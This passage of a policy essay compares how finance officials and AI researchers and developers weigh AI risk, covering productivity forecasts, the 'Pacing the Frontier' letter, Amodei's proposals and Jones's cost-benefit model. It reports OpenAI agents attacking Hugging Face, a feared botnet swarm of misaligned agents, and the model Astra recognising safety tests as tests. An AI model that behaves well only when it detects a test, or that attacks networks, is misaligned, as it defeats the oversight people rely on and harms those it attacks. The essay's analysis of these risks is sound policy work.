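Korinek proposes to spread the gains through a small basic income that the government could increase if AGI arrived. The payment system would then already exist when people needed it. But even £100 a month for 50 million adults would cost £60 billion a year, about 2% of British GDP, and most of it would go to people who still have jobs. To raise the payment to a level people could live on, the government would need a source of revenue that doesn't depend on wages.

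Barr would start with training and help in finding new jobs, although he admits that the record of such efforts is "not encouraging". Retraining works best in his gradual scenario and would do little in Korinek's fastest one, where AI might be able to do the new job before the worker had learned it.

### Do official forecasts assume that AI progress will be slow?

Technologists who expect AGI within a few years find the official numbers hard to take seriously, because they are far too small for an economy in which machines can do every job. The OBR's central estimate of 0.2 percentage points a year would leave output per hour only about 2% higher after a decade than it would have been without AI. Its highest estimate, 0.8 percentage points, would leave it about 8% higher.

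Economists have good reasons to expect a delay before AI raises productivity. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came only in the mid-1990s. Companies first have to buy software, train people and reorganise their work, and measured productivity can fall in the meantime. In a 2025 paper, Fed staff expected generative AI to follow a similar path, according to Gizmodo's *AI Won't Boost Human Productivity Just Yet*. Goldman Sachs economists expected the effect on American growth to start showing in 2027 and peak in the 2030s.

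Large gains in one industry can also have a small effect on the whole economy. If AI doubled productivity in an industry that employs 10% of workers, and demand for its products stayed the same, the industry would need half as many workers. That would free 5% of the workforce for other jobs, for a one-time gain of roughly 5% in total output, or less if they moved into low-productivity jobs.

Officials can also point out that the statistics have changed little so far, but if productivity gains arrive late, this is only weak evidence against a fast transformation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official gives a fast transformation a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 70% chance that productivity statistics would still look ordinary in 2026 if it happens, and a 90% chance if AI spreads gradually instead. After seeing ordinary statistics, she should lower her 10% only to about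 8%.

Financial officials take rapid AI progress into account when they consider cyberattacks, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did in June. The OBR's long-term projections, published the following month, include AI as one modest influence on productivity among several. These positions are compatible, since a model can attack a computer network before organisations such as hospitals have made the changes needed to benefit from AI. But a model that can carry out a long attack on its own may soon be able to do long office tasks too, and the OBR's range makes little allowance for that.

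Typical expert opinion is fairly close to the officials' view. Money and Banking describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which several hundred experts most often ranked AI's eventual importance with that of electricity and the car. They gave it about a one-in-three chance of matching the printing press. On that evidence, modest gains are a defensible central forecast for the next few years, though probably on the low side.

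Planning for the expected outcome is not enough, because governments also prepare for outcomes they don't expect. Supervisors, for example, test banks against deep recessions that they consider unlikely. No one has tested the public finances in the same way against an AI scenario that combines rapid growth with a collapse in wages, as Korinek's model does. The OBR's wage scenario leaves growth unchanged, and a separate scenario covers higher productivity. Running the two together over ten years instead of 45 would show a finance ministry how soon its revenue from taxes on wages could run short, and how much it would need to raise from profits or consumption by then.

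## How officials' priorities compare with those of AI researchers and developers

Officials, AI researchers and developers all worry about cyberattacks, but officials mostly try to protect the financial system from the models, while researchers and developers pay more attention to the models themselves. The UK Office for Budget Responsibility's lowest and highest estimates of what AI will add to productivity growth differ by less than a percentage point a year, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the technology could kill everyone. Many of the people building it want governments to be able to slow it down.

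### Where researchers agree and disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing researchers have to a common position. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the series, but Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It does conclude that governments and companies will need layered safeguards and a more resilient society, with better detection tools and stronger institutions, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Central bankers could readily agree with the conclusion about resilience.

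Other parts are further from a central bank's work. The report uses "systemic risks" in its own sense, which includes threats to human autonomy. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, published in July, is mostly about the models. It covers how to assess their risks, specify what they should do, build them to that specification and check that they meet it.

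AI researchers who agree on what to study can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, says experts are split between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

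### The letter from the companies' employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, though they did not ask for a slowdown now.

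*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the open letter and gives a count of its signatures. At the time of the count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

The signatories had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies and countries must coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Soares, who doesn't work at any of these companies, found the letter too soft. He sees little use in "security measures" and "oversight" once AI systems are seriously improving themselves.

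Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* divides the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having an option to slow down is a good response. One can accept the first claim and doubt the others. Ball later wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that humans must stay in control of AI development, but he also worried that fear of self-improvement would lead to bans on useful work, including in medicine.

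### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but OpenAI expected a slowdown to be needed only "at some point", while Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was soon calling for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI was helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

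Amodei's first proposal, borrowed from banking, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access to AI companies that supervisors have at some large banks, where they work in the offices alongside staff. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the US to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. In September he still expected companies to rely heavily on voluntary standards while legislation was under way, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

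By 30 November Amodei thought self-regulation was not enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account of his second essay, reports that he proposes letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei described the company's measures as experiments, so it could drop them.

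Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's benefits, doesn't want authoritarian states to develop it first, and believes that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that even Anthropic's best practices remain badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify the company's helping to drive the race.

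Both companies also have safety frameworks, their own published rules for what precautions a model's capabilities call for. These depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" reach its framework's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that Anthropic had redacted too much of the data for others to check, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster.

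Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast that campaigns on AI risk, reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This means each company is only as careful as its least careful serious rival. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because of the hacking ability of its model Astra. But Rodriguez also reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, but the company released it.

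### Comparing the priorities

| | Economic officials | Researchers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Halted payments, banks short of cash, a market crash | Misuse, malfunctions and damage to society; for some, human extinction | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons, economic disruption |
| Time horizon | Months for patching, decades for tax revenue | No agreed date | 6 to 12 months for a much more destructive swarm (Amodei) |
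| Thing to be made safe | Banks, their suppliers and the financial system | The model, and society's ability to cope with it | The model and the way companies train it |
| Preferred instrument | Patching, recovery, oversight of suppliers | Layered safeguards and research; some would stop development | Outside evaluators, waiting periods, limits on training and release |
| Evidence required before acting | Little before telling banks to prepare; no agreed standard for restricting a model | Disputed, because tests may not predict real behaviour | Capability thresholds, which companies largely set and judge themselves |

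The harms that concern officials and AI developers overlap more than they appear to in the table. Amodei's botnet is a cyberattack, and he measured it in dollars, as a finance ministry would. An attack that did $300 billion of damage would cost about 1% of a year's US output. But officials generally imagine an attack that ends, after which banks rebuild and markets recover. If humans lost control of an AI, its attack might not end, and nobody could stop it by arresting someone or paying a ransom.

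Biological weapons have almost no place in the officials' list, although a pandemic would certainly hurt banks.

Amodei is in more of a hurry than the officials. His 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027. The ECB gave banks less than four months to write their plans, which is fast for a supervisor, but replacing an old banking system can take years. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, J.R.R. Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. The comparison is unfair to the officials who met the banks within days of the Mythos announcement, but the search for release protocols has been slow.

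Limits on training would help banks mainly by slowing the arrival of later models. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes restricts a developer's use of a model to build its successor, so it doesn't guarantee banks any time to patch before the model goes on sale. But if a developer would otherwise produce a much better model every six months, and the wait added a full 90 days to each cycle, banks would face four new generations instead of six over three years.

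Officials can tell a bank to prepare on fairly thin evidence, because faster patching is useful however large the threat from AI turns out to be. Stopping a model requires stronger evidence, because a mistake would deprive people of a useful product and cost investors money, so someone has to decide what test result would justify it. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. Even well-chosen thresholds will miss some dangerous models if models behave well because they detect that they are being tested.

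### "Loss of control" in official texts

Neither the FSB press release of 31 August nor the FSB's web summary of Bailey's letter to the G20 contains the phrase "loss of control" or any word beginning with "misalign" or "catastroph". The closest phrase in either is "increasingly sophisticated autonomy". This is weak evidence, because both texts are only a few paragraphs long and summarise a letter, and a word search misses the same idea expressed in other words.

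The idea does appear elsewhere. The FSB's 2024 report included a paragraph on a misaligned AI that starts a bank run. In June, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote about AI that helps to build AI, and in November it wrote about the difficulty of aligning and controlling agents. The Dallas Fed article included extinction as a hypothetical scenario.

Bailey has started to sound more like the researchers. He called for an AI "kill switch", according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 30 September 2026). The phrase could mean anything from a way to switch off a bank's own AI agents to the power to shut down a developer's model, and the two would need very different laws.

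Economic authorities are aware of the risk of losing control of AI, but apart from Bailey's requests on model release and a kill switch, they have seldom proposed measures to address it.

### What is it worth to avoid a catastrophe?

Governments often spend money to reduce the risk of deaths, and economists have a standard method for deciding how much to spend. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million, which would prevent one death on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Transportation use roughly this value for a life when they write safety rules.

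Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this method to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. US output is about $85,000 per person a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to eliminate the risk. Since the $100,000 reflects the value of all a person's remaining years, Jones suggests spreading the cost over 10 or 20 years, at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

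Jones compares this with Covid-19, which he estimates killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. Americans responded by cutting back their activity, losing nearly 4% of GDP. Jones acknowledges that nobody chose that figure as the best amount, but it shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a fairly small chance of death.

Spending may not remove the whole risk, so Jones also built a model. It assumes:

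- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, which comes at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- An amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these assumptions, the March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Klement calculates in *Preventing the Terminator scenario* that this is four times what the US government spends on defence. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if people can remove only a fifth of a 1% risk. Giving some weight to future generations raises the recommendation to 29.5%.

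A hand calculation does not support the draft's large numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' output. On Jones's assumptions, this would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. He reduces the value of a life to about $6.8 million, because people will be ten years older by then and later benefits count for a little less. The cut in risk is therefore worth about $23,000 a person. But the model uses a consumption figure of $56,000 a year, so the spending costs about $88,000 a person, nearly four times the benefit.

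The mistake appears to be a mix-up of units, since the draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. With the same unit for both, the model recommends no spending in the baseline case and some only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, it recommends spending 8.3% of GDP a year. The lower median in the researchers' survey was also 5%, although the survey didn't limit the question to the next ten years.

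The simpler calculation still holds, and it supports cheap precautions. Suppose better testing cost the US $10 billion and reduced the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.001 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that would save 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion. The case for spending therefore depends mainly on how much safety the money buys, which nobody has measured well for AI. Jones tells Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly how much to spend.

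Economic analysis of this kind doesn't always lead to caution. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality, since people who may die of cancer could benefit from faster medical research.

In the statements on frontier AI described above, the US Treasury, UK Treasury and G20 finance ministers do not value the lives at risk in this way, though officials may have done so in internal work. The agencies that Jones cites regulate pollution and transport, where deaths are the main harm from an accident. Finance officials are more used to measuring lost output, and it is not obvious how to apply that measure to human extinction.

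### Why the priorities differ

Legal mandates explain much of the difference in tools, since supervisors have power over banks but not over AI developers. Daily Sabah's *AI hopes, fears dominate central bankers' meeting in Portugal* reports that many speakers at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra in the summer feared that finance officials had few, if any, tools to stop AI from causing harm. The US Treasury took on formal duties on frontier models when President Trump's June order assigned them.

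Mandates don't explain what officials choose to talk about. Finance ministers have said less about catastrophic risk than central bankers have, even though ministers sit in cabinet and can propose laws on almost anything. The G20 ministers left the release of models out of their statement, while the Bank of England, which has a much narrower mandate, has written about self-improving AI and uncontrollable agents.

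The Bank of England's published records of 2026 are closer to the researchers' concerns than those of most other central banks, which may be because it can consult AISI. The ESRB also became more alarmed about cyber risk as AISI's results came in. However, the US Treasury's public work still concentrated on cyberattacks and liability, even though it could talk to the developers and the National Security Agency. A better understanding of the models doesn't necessarily change policy, either. The Bank still mainly demands that British firms be able to recover.

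Officials may think a catastrophe is much less likely than AI researchers and developers do. There is some evidence for this. Dallas Fed economists saw little sign of either of their extreme scenarios, and Barr judged that gradual adoption fits the data best. But economists differ on the risk. Jones takes the danger seriously, and so does the economics writer Noah Smith, who said in his introduction to Fist and Khan's article that he saw a substantial chance that AI would kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses.

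In the model with consistent units, an official who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% would spend nothing, while a researcher who puts it at 5% would spend trillions of dollars, even if they agree about everything else. Economic authorities have published almost no estimates of this risk, so it is impossible to know how many of them would put it at 1% and how many have never been asked. Mandates are the best-supported explanation for what officials do, and expertise probably helps explain which of them discuss loss of control at all.

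### Is resilience enough?

There is a good case for leaving models to AI specialists and banks to bank supervisors. Supervisors have the knowledge and powers to deal with banks, and their work also protects against models that no release protocol can control, such as one a hostile government has built in secret or one anybody can already download. Bengio and colleagues want more resilience as well as better safeguards. Sam Altman does too. After the Hugging Face attack, he said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On that view, limits on models exist partly to give the officials' approach a chance to work.

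The objection to resilience is that it does not address the source of the risk. If better recovery halves the damage from each attack but new models triple the number of attacks, total damage rises by half. Plans to rebuild a bank from bare machines, such as those the Bank of England has encouraged, also assume that attacks will pause long enough for the bank to reconnect, which may not happen if a swarm of AI agents controls a large part of the internet.

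Relying on resilience also puts the costs on the wrong companies, because banks pay for the patches and spare systems while AI developers decide how dangerous the next model will be. At Sintra, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England suggested an insurance scheme against cyberattacks, modelled on deposit insurance. If only banks paid the premiums, the scheme would spread losses without giving developers any reason to be careful. Charging developers according to the risks of their models would give them more reason to be careful, but someone would first have to measure those risks.

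National limits on release would also leave a gap, because the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", as Bailey told the G20 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

The division of labour makes sense only if someone with powers comparable to a bank supervisor's does the other half of the work. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, that half is still largely voluntary. Finance officials also cannot leave it entirely to others. The Institute for Progress, a think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China, which Bessent helped to create, to draw up guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that both countries follow them.
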